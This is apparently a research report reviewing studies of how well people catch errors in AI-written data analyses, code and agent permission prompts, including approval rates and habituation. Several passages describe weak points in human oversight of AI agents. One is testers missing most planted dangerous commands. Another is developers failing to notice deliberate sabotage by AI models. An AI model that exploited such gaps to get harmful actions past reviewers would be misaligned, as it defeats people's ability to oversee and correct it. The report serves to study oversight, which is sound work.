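Even catching 35 of the 39 wrong analyses would not by itself show that reviewers could tell wrong analyses from correct ones. Three-quarters of the sessions involved a wrong analysis, and someone who rejected everything would have caught all 39. We would also need to know how often reviewers rejected correct analyses. The flights task had two separate faults, so a reviewer could reject the analysis after finding only one. If they then asked for a correction, the other might remain.

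The conditions of the 2024 study probably helped participants in some ways. The researchers warned them that the analysis might be wrong and gave them tables of the intermediate steps, which an analyst with an ordinary notebook would have to produce herself. In other ways the task was harder than normal work, because the data was unfamiliar and participants couldn't run any code. Analysts do seem to want to run code when they review a notebook. In *NotebookRAG* (2026), a study of a system that generates notebooks, 24 experienced analysts only had to rate the quality of some notebooks, but most of them ran cells and some changed the code to explore further. Participants in the 2024 study might therefore have caught more errors in a live notebook.

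Participants also had far more than a minute for each review. In the main part of the session, which lasted about 40 minutes, they checked an average of 2.4 analyses each, or one every 17 minutes. That includes time spent understanding someone else's data and filling in a short survey, so an analyst reviewing her own work should be faster. Under the earlier cost model, a 17-minute review that caught 90 percent of errors would save time overall only if the average loss per analysis without review was more than 19 minutes. If one analysis in ten were wrong, each error would have to waste more than three hours.

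### Business users who saw no code

Many people who ask an AI to analyse data can't read the code. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether such people could find flaws from a description of what the code did. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and regularly used marketing data, but none had professional experience of programming or data science.

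Each participant assessed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. The analyses addressed broad business questions, such as why sales peaked on certain dates. Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, wrote code for each question and revised it until it ran. It then described its methods and results in plain English, and the researchers corrected the description wherever it didn't match the code. Participants saw only this description, so they could not have caught an invented function in the code.

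The study gave participants several reasons to be careful. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some could be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

The ten participants found 79 flaws between them, about one for each description they read. But no flaw was found consistently, and many were spotted by only one person. All ten missed some of the flaws that could have led directly to a bad decision.

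| Flaw in the AI's analysis | How many of the ten found it |
|---|---|
| Tested a single price, $1,000, when the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | 5 |
| Ignored holidays when explaining peaks in sales | A minority |
| Considered only past levels of spending when looking for ways to increase sales | None |
| Left out useful variables, such as the delayed effect of marketing | None |

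The first three require little or no technical knowledge. A marketer knows that sales rise around holidays and that spending more is an obvious way to try to increase sales. Virk and Liu suggest that people struggled to apply what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Participants were also better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, which makes sense because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice.

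In one task, the AI chose between two ways of predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 134 million. The square root of that, about 11,600, is roughly the size of a typical prediction error. That would be excellent if weekly sales were 5 million and terrible if they were 15,000, but the description gave no sales figure for comparison. One marketing associate saw no obvious problem and thought that comparing two methods was productive. A chief marketing officer reasonably objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

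Some complaints were mistaken. One participant wanted the AI to use more of the data for testing its predictions than for building the model, which would usually be a bad idea, although the test set was very small (a fifth of 27 weeks, or five to six weeks). Acting on every objection from a reviewer like this would make some analyses worse.

Virk and Liu conclude that business professionals cannot reliably verify such analyses on their own. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten participants, but the result is hard to explain away as carelessness. A better objection is that the researchers had to decide what counted as a flaw. Failing to mention that an analysis left out a variable that might have been useful is less worrying than approving a report of 5 returned products when the answer is 2, because the omission is a weakness and the wrong count is an error. However, half the participants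 missed the single tested price, which is much closer to a plain error.

These people also had no tables to open, unlike the software company's staff, who relied on them when something looked odd. Some asked for charts or concrete figures. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't show how much access to the data would have helped.

### Clearer steps and alternative methods

Virk and Liu ran a second survey with 18 new participants to find out why people missed so much. They thought people might overlook the AI's decisions when these were buried in paragraphs, so they broke each description into separate steps. They also thought people might accept a decision because they couldn't think of another option, so for half of the tasks they included two alternative methods with each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

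The clearer steps made a large difference to only one flaw, the single tested price:

| Description of the analysis | Participants who found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraphs (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

A short, separate step plausibly makes it easier to see that the AI tested one price where the task gave a range, and the alternatives may have made this harder to see again. But the samples are tiny. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.14 for 8 of 9 versus 5 of 10, and p = 0.13 for 8 of 9 versus 4 of 9. Either gap could easily be due to chance, especially since this flaw showed the clearest improvement out of many. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so formatting wasn't the only change since the first.

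The alternatives had mixed effects on the other tasks. On four of the eight, people who saw them found the most flaws by a large margin. On three, people found more flaws with the separate steps alone. This happened in the sales-prediction task even though one alternative there pointed directly to a flaw in the analysis by replacing the mean squared error with R-squared, which runs from 0 to 100 percent and is easier to interpret.

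When the alternatives did seem to help, people found flaws that were not directly related to them. The alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder in general, though Virk and Liu describe this as early evidence. Two participants said the alternatives were too technical or too focused on methods.

Some people recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others didn't. Neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. This complicates the cost model's assumption that a reviewer who reads for longer will catch more. Extra time may not help much if the reviewer doesn't know what would count as a problem.

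### Analysts working with agents that run code

Both studies used models that are now old, and neither let people run the code. A limited search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that compared insert-only with auto-run, so this report has no direct evidence on whether analysts catch more errors when they have to run each cell themselves.

Some recent experiments come close to measuring whether analysts catch errors. In the user study for *MUSE*, participants completed 90 percent of their data-science tasks with the tool. They did equally well in one of the two comparison conditions but completed only 50 percent in the other. This is encouraging for tools that help people supervise an agent. But success rates don't measure how well people review, because a person can complete a task without noticing an error, for example if the agent didn't make one.

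*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a more direct test of reviewing. The experimenters inserted 36 errors into a research paper written by an AI agent, then gave the paper and its code to eight machine-learning researchers. Each had an hour to find as many problems as possible, or less than two minutes per inserted error. Because the experimenters knew the errors, they could score what each reviewer found. They compared four reviewers who had help from an AI auditor with four who didn't, which is very few per group when reviewers differ as much as they did in the business surveys. The reviewers were also checking finished work, so they didn't have to decide whether to run a cell.

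In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) studied people working on their own data, which neither of the two main studies did. Ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue used Claude Science, a research tool from Anthropic that writes and runs code. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can show how people checked the agent's work but not what share of its mistakes they caught.

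All ten participants assessed the agent's work by inspecting images, which they interpreted using their knowledge of the tissue. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing as it ran. The agent kept working after it had given one biologist a processed image, and the biologist decided to stop it "because I don't know what it's doing". The biologist later looked through the files and logs, opened the data in napari, a familiar image viewer, and concluded that the agent had processed the image correctly.

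The agent produced 75 charts and images across the ten sessions, none of them interactive. Biologists who wanted to zoom in on particular cells had to do it elsewhere, and four of them opened napari a total of 17 times. One first tried to get the agent to set up an interactive view. After the first failed attempt, it took 24 minutes, several script changes and some configuration outside the tool to get a view the biologist could use to check the result.

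## Do programmers catch errors in generated code?

Programmers can read the code itself, which the marketers in Virk and Liu's study never saw. In the most direct recent test, Kaufman and Murali's *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged short pieces of AI-written code. They recognised 49 percent of the faulty pieces and wrongly rejected 26 percent of the correct ones.

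### Judging one line of generated code

The pieces of code were assertions, lines that check a result and stop the program with an error if the check fails. An assistant might add `assert len(monthly) == 12` to the code behind the analyst's sales chart. That check would pass because the chart has twelve bars, and she might then trust the chart more.

Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote the assertions for 26 short functions, with one correct and one incorrect assertion per function. Participants saw each assertion with its function and a description of the function's purpose. Each participant judged up to ten assertions, spending about two minutes on each.

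One function takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. This was its incorrect assertion, with the variables renamed:

```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in first
                         if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])
```

For the lists `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, so it raises an error on a correct answer. The part with `count` counts repeats in the result, which has none, so it only appears to deal with them. Only 10 percent of the people who judged this assertion realised it was wrong.

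Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. This supports Spinellis's suspicion that reviewers can't tell how well they have understood code. If the analyst rereads only the cells she feels unsure about, she will probably miss many of the faulty ones.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment, which made no overall difference to accuracy. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made people more confident than no comment did, and less accurate than comments that described it exactly.

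People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Some of the extra time was probably spent after they had found the fault, so the difference does not show that reading for longer would have helped. Kaufman and Murali had ten other programmers think aloud while judging five assertions each, and these programmers usually worked through a failing example to confirm a fault they already suspected.

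In those sessions, programmers were wrong in seven of the 12 judgements they based at least partly on a feeling that the code looked right or wrong, compared with only four of the other 38.

### Catching faults or rejecting everything

The five functions from the think-aloud sessions show why a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. These are the figures from the main experiment:

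| Function | Rejected the incorrect assertion | Rejected the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (the example above) | 10% | 8% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% |

On `common`, nearly everyone accepted both versions, and on `match_parens`, most people rejected both. If we counted only the incorrect assertions, reviewers would seem terrible at the first task and excellent at the second, but they couldn't tell right from wrong in either, although they clearly could on `any_int`. Kaufman and Murali chose these functions as extreme cases, and only about a dozen people judged each version, so the table shows what can happen rather than what is typical.

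The earlier calculation left out false alarms, which matter more when most of the code is fine. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 cells, of which 20 (2 percent) are faulty. At the experiment's rates, she would catch about 10 of the faulty cells and wrongly object to about 256 of the others. If each error she caught would have wasted 200 minutes, her 1,000 minutes of reading would save about 1,960 minutes. But if she needs five minutes (an invented figure) to settle each false alarm, the review takes 2,280 minutes in total, which is more time than it saves.

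In practice, she would probably become less suspicious after a few dozen false alarms. She would then reject fewer correct cells but miss more faults. Half of the assertions in the experiment were meant to be faulty, so its rates may not apply to work where faults are rare.

The experiment also tested assertions rather than whole programs. A reviewer of a long cell has more places to look, but may also be able to run it and check the output. The experiment is good evidence that competent programmers miss faults in code they can read, but the cost model shouldn't use the 49 percent figure for every kind of cell.

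### Repairing code and looking at code

Two other experiments from 2026 planted faults in code but didn't measure whether people could find them unaided.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course. The students wrote prompts for GPT-4o mini, and a system ran the resulting code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small fault that made it fail. The students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but not that some were deliberate.

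Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the fault had been planted than when their own prompt had caused the failure. Beginners can evidently repair many nearly correct programs once a failed test shows that something is wrong. The analyst has no such test for her twelve-bar chart, so she would have to notice the problem herself before she could fix the code.

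The other experiment, reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Human developers had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Different participants saw the same passage with and without the label, so any difference came from the label, not the code.

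People looked longer at labelled code. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent. Many participants said they had also read it more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't support this. People tend to move their eyes in shorter jumps when they inspect something closely, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

The researchers planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they told participants they would not be assessed and did not count the faults they found. Looking for longer could still help, as Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who spent longer looking at buggy code found more bugs. But this is a correlation, and someone may look at a line for longer because they have already noticed something odd.

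Earlier eye-tracking studies summarised by Khojah and colleagues also found that knowing where code came from changes where people look. Programmers who knew that GitHub Copilot had written the code searched more and switched more often between the code and its comments. In another study, reviewers shifted their attention from the code to the tests when the code was labelled as machine-written. That study also found no significant difference in the length of eye jumps, so two experiments suggest that a label changes how people spend their time without making them read more closely.

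The label in the new study included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt. Seven treated it as documentation, five as a requirement to check the code against, and two as both. Those who treated it as a requirement looked back and forth between the prompt and the code, which seems a good way to find a misunderstood request.

### Is generated code harder to review than human code?

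People miss many errors in code that other people wrote. Myers (1978), in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, gave 59 experienced professionals a small program with 15 known errors, and on average they found about a third. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63 percent of the errors and were overconfident.

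The 49 percent in Kaufman and Murali's experiment falls between these figures. This is mildly reassuring but proves little, because a detection rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers choose, and the three experiments used different faults, people and kinds of code.

Ordinary code review doesn't provide a better baseline, because much of it isn't about finding errors. Khojah and colleagues cite a finding by Beller and colleagues that only 15 percent of the changes resulting from code review affect what the code does. The rest mostly improve its structure or documentation. The figure covers only changes people made, so it doesn't measure how many faults they missed.

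To answer the question properly, researchers would have to give the same reviewers human-written and AI-written code with comparable faults, then count the faults they found in each. None of the recent experiments described here did that. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveys reviewers of AI-written contributions to software projects, still lists reviewers' fatigue and their trust in automation among the topics that need controlled studies.

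Weaker evidence suggests that generated code takes more work to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. The code may have been harder to understand or have contained more faults, or reviewers may have been more suspicious of it. ITPro reports that in a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, 38 percent of developers said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

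By contrast, developers in an experiment by Borg (2025) found other people's code neither systematically easier nor harder to build on when the original programmer had used an AI assistant. But those programmers had probably already corrected some of the assistant's mistakes, while nobody has yet corrected a newly generated notebook cell.

On balance, "about as hard" is a safer conclusion than "harder".

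### Why readers miss faults

The most popular explanation for why programmers miss errors in generated code is probably the code's fluency. Spinellis argues that human programmers make mistakes for many different reasons, such as slips, overload or misremembering, and that a reviewer who thinks differently has a good chance of noticing them. A language model produces whatever is likely to come next, so even its mistakes tend to resemble correct code.

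Some research on the code itself fits this. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human code with code from three models. The generated code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) also describes generated code as often compact and regular, and advises reviewers not to look only for excessive complexity. One game developer in the eye-tracking study became suspicious of AI-written code when it was strangely complex. A reviewer who relies on that cue could easily pass a short, tidy cell that drops the year.

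However, these studies show only that faulty code can look neat. To show that neatness misleads reviewers, an experiment would have to present the same fault in neat and messy code. The closest evidence comes from Kaufman and Murali's experiment, in which incomplete comments raised participants' confidence without improving their accuracy. This supports the narrower claim that a plausible explanation can make people overconfident.

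Reviewers also did not write the code themselves, which is a good reason to expect review to be hard. To write the two lines for the sales chart, the analyst would have to decide how to represent a month, and might then think of the year. When she reads them, someone else has already made that decision. But a colleague reviewing a merge hasn't written the code either, so this can't explain why generated code would be harder to review than human code. Borg's result also gives no sign that it is harder.

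Overreliance has more direct support, although the results are mixed. According to Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), developers who worked with an AI assistant questioned its code less than developers working in pairs questioned each other's. If correct and incorrect assertions were evenly split, Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted about 62 percent overall, a moderate lean towards accepting. They may have trusted the AI too much, or it may be harder to find a fault than to confirm that code is correct. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no group judging human-written assertions.

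The eye-tracking result seems to conflict with this, because an AI label made people look longer at the code. The difference may be due to the participants' role. Khojah and colleagues asked people to act as reviewers, who could use the label to decide which code to suspect. Developers in a pair-programming session are trying to get something done with the assistant's help. The analyst who asks for a chart is doing the same, so the pair-programming study is probably the better guide to how she will behave.

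*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) tested developers with deliberate sabotage rather than honest mistakes. Of more than 100 developers working with recent AI models, 94 percent failed to notice the sabotage, which the study attributes partly to minimal review and too much trust.

Length is the last of the usual explanations. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models the same 4,442 Java tasks. Two of the models show how much the reading load can vary:

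| Model | Lines of code per task | Tests passed | Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | Likely bugs per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 77% | 1.14 | 9.5 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 27 | 60% | 2.05 | 5.6 |

The stronger model passed more tests, and its code had fewer likely bugs per line but was three times as long. A reviewer would have had more to read and more bugs to find in each task. The bug counts come from Sonar's own automatic checker, which can't detect whether a program does what it was meant to do, so the counts leave out many silent errors.

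More code takes more time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a controlled trial at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers also saw AI-written fixes based on their own comments. Feedback from engineers suggested that reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too.

But length can't be the main reason people missed half of the incorrect assertions, because those were only a line or two long. The incorrect assertions were also slightly more complex on average, but this didn't account for the gap in accuracy. Length probably makes review worse by using up the reader's time, but none of these experiments tested this by planting the same fault in a short cell and a long one.

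### Copilot, Codex and the security results

The first experiments with coding assistants studied people writing code with help, so they measured prompting, reviewing and editing together. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people programming tasks with and without Copilot. Most preferred having Copilot, but it didn't clearly make them faster or more successful, and they had trouble understanding and debugging its code. An early study of people without much programming background found a similar weakness. According to HackerNoon's *Beyond The Final Answer*, users of GridBook, which turns plain-language requests into formulas, could see each formula but mostly judged it by "eyeballing" the result.

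In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave security-related tasks to 47 people, some of whom had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) found much less cause for concern. They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, and those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10 percent higher than those without one. The 2025 survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* describes a study of student programmers that also found a small overall effect on security.

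The tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Perry's participants had to do things like encrypt a message, and weak encryption scrambles a message just as strong encryption does, so someone who runs the code sees nothing wrong. In a C program that manages a list, many security faults are memory errors, and some crash the program or corrupt the list while the student is testing it. The two studies also conflict less than their headlines suggest, because a small increase in one kind of bug is compatible with a larger increase in another.

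Later research has confirmed one part of Perry's result more firmly than the other. Benchmarks continue to find that working generated code is often insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. In another, most of the working solutions written by coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. However, these benchmarks tested models, and no people reviewed the code.

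There is less new evidence about whether an assistant makes people falsely confident about security. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which 60 freelance developers will repair vulnerable programs with and without an AI assistant. Hidden tests will check for "fake fixes", which pass the visible functional tests but leave the program open to attack. The researchers expect more fake fixes with AI help. A pilot with eight PhD students and GPT-4o mini had the opposite result, with two fake fixes among 16 submissions written without the assistant and none among 16 written with it, but these numbers are far too small to settle the question.

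The experiments also asked people to do quite different things:

| Experiment | People | Source of the code | Task | Did it measure unaided fault detection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Judge assertions | Yes |
| Pădurean and colleagues | 917 students | GPT-4o mini | Repair code that had failed tests | No, tests revealed the faults |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | People, with some AI labels | Review four files | No, it measured eye movements |
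| Perry and colleagues | 47 people | Participants, some using Codex | Write security-related code | No, it measured the finished code |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Participants, some using an AI assistant | Write a C program | No, it measured the finished code |
| Biolo and colleagues, pilot | 8 PhD students | Open-source projects | Repair vulnerable code | No, participants knew there was a vulnerability |

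Only the first row gives a direct estimate of d, the share of errors a reviewer catches. A programmer who finishes a task with insecure code may have missed a fault in the assistant's suggestion, introduced one while editing it, or never thought about security.

### Experience and the type of fault

Experience helps programmers catch errors, but not consistently. Spinellis argues that junior programmers are more at risk, because people with little skill often lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. Several studies support this. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) cites research suggesting that students who struggle with programming overestimate how often generated code is correct. In Perry's experiment, people without security experience were more likely to use the assistant's code unedited. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a small debugging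 experiment with GPT-4o mini, found that experts could often recognise and ignore an invented answer, while novices were at serious risk of following it.

Yet Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or familiarity with AI tools predicted accuracy. One likely reason is that the study included few real novices, since all participants had to be able to read Python and most had one to ten years of experience. The functions were also small puzzles that took no specialist knowledge to understand. Experience may matter more when the reviewer has to know that an encryption method is obsolete, or that July's sales are never lower than June's.

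The type of fault seems to make a larger difference:

| Type of fault | How it can come to light | What the studies show about people |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Running the code | Students could often repair nearly correct code after a failed test |
| Logic error | Comparing the code with its purpose, or trying an input with a known answer | Programmers caught 49% of incorrect assertions |
| Security fault | Reading with security knowledge, or simulating an attack | People using an assistant were overconfident; no detection rate from reading alone |
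| Missing requirement | Comparing the code with a complete statement of what it should do | 75% noticed in one case where the description stated the requirement |

Serious faults are no easier to find than minor ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which even expert developers given an AI-written review found more minor problems but no more of the severe ones.

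The figure for missing requirements comes from `any_int`, where the incorrect assertion left out the description's condition that all the numbers must be whole. In the think-aloud sessions, programmers looked for each condition from the description in the assertion and noticed the missing one. Virk and Liu's marketers had no such list, and none of them noticed that an analysis had left out the delayed effect of marketing. "Plot sales by month" doesn't mention the year either, so an analyst who checks the two lines against her request word by word won't find anything missing.

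## How much review happens in ordinary work?

In most of the experiments above, people knew they were supposed to judge code. At work they can skip that step, and their tools record some of what they do.

### One company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 196,212 of the company's pull requests, which are programmers' requests to merge changes into the shared code, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

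| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares cover all pull requests except those from bots, so they don't show how often people reviewed AI-written code. The company labelled almost no pull requests as AI-authored at the start and about 90 percent by the end. He and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were no less likely to review the labelled ones, so review seems to have become rarer for both kinds.

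The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell because the company's engineers produced 3.1 times as many as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people would have reviewed 89, and 11 would have gone through without human review. By the end, those 100 had become 310. People reviewed about 211 of them, more than twice as many as before, and about 99 went through without human review, nine times as many as before.

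The median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled, while the number of pull requests they commented on stayed at about three a month. A reviewer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without a comment. But if reviewers had read the extra changes as closely as the others, they would probably have commented on a few more pull requests.

Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week after an AI-authored change, its author did more bug fixing, but work on new features rose about as much. Perhaps the missing reviews had not been catching much, or AI reviewers caught the same problems. Perhaps the changes contained silent errors that nobody had found yet, so nobody had undone them. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and the data come from one company that was unusually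 keen on AI and didn't limit its engineers' spending on it.

### Open-source projects

In public projects, people review AI-written code less than code written by people, though the size of the gap depends on how researchers count reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Pull requests by people in the same projects were more likely to be reviewed only by people. When people commented on an agent's work, they were often telling the agent what to do next, so a simple count of human comments would overstate how much they reviewed.

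*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development, where review is more common. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came mostly from a few very productive people. The contributors it calls "fleet operators" had a review rate below 30 percent in the full data. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before any AI use was detectable, so some of the people who now use agents most heavily were already working with less review.

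*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and suggests that many of them dealt with easy tasks. A project could sensibly merge a spelling correction without review. Even when a pull request has no explicit review, its author may have read every line before submitting it.

### How often people approve an agent's actions

Permission prompts are closer to the analyst's situation, because the person who asked for the work decides whether an action should happen. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 percent.

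Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in that mode. About half the users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. One common rule allows any command that starts Python. Because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere, Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command.

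The 97 percent therefore excludes actions that people had already decided not to be asked about. The share of all actions that went ahead without an objection was probably even higher. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used an AI classifier by default, so many users no longer see most of these prompts.

People use automatic approval more as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

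That is plausible, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the company published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, so experienced users may have differed from casual ones from the start. Interruptions are also an imprecise measure of supervision. The most common reason for them was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), but another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to prevent damage.

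### What an approval rate leaves out

A reviewer who approves 97 percent of prompts might be excellent or useless. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times and 30 of the actions are harmful:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt and makes no mistakes | 97% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 |
| Rejects 30 prompts at random | 97% | About 1 of 30 | About 29 of 970 |

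If only five in 1,000 actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent, and a reviewer who approved 97 percent would look overcautious. Most agent actions are probably harmless. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models and estimated that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, although its own model did the rating.

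Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many of the proposed actions were harmful and which ones people rejected. It would also help to know what happened after each rejection. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. If an analyst rejects one command and approves its replacement, the logged approval rate is 50 percent, whether the replacement was safer or did the same damage in a different way.

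Some evidence suggests that people don't approve everything automatically. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. These rejections may have little to do with danger, because a plan is easy to read and a person can reject it just because she has thought of something better. But they do show that the same product can get people to object. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions when the agent made mistakes, which wouldn't happen if they paid no attention to the agent.

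Even a careful person sometimes can't make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide (a few reports involved both). One prompt was for approval to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but doesn't show the code in the file. A notebook prompt that shows only a cell's identifier also leaves out the code.

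### A dangerous command among routine ones

The direct way to separate the two reviewers in the table is to plant a harmful action and see who stops it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.)

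Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught just six that the classifier let through, so using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

This is far below the 49 percent of faulty assertions that Kaufman and Murali's programmers recognised, even though a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to spot than a subtle mistake in a line of Python. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Still, Kaufman and Murali's participants only had to judge code, while the testers were trying to finish a coding job and the prompts interrupted them. People normally see permission prompts while they are trying to do something else, so experiments on judging code may greatly overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in daily work.

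The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because they were working in an environment set up for the study, where a deletion would have done them no harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so their 13.6 percent could include some people who refused commands more or less at random. The company also had a reason to want a low number, because it was explaining why it had replaced manual approval as the default.

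It is more cautious elsewhere. Its earlier post says that letting the classifier decide is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and the August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Willison, who blogs about software and AI, accepts that constant confirmations don't make people behave safely, but notes that the classifier would still have missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

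Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the job was, and the comparison leaves out every session that wasn't flagged.

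### Habituation

The testers did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

A likely cause is **habituation**, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated without consequence. Experiments on computer security warnings have measured it directly. In one, researchers recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings dropped over the week but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps saw warnings about each app's permissions and heeded them substantially less as the weeks passed.

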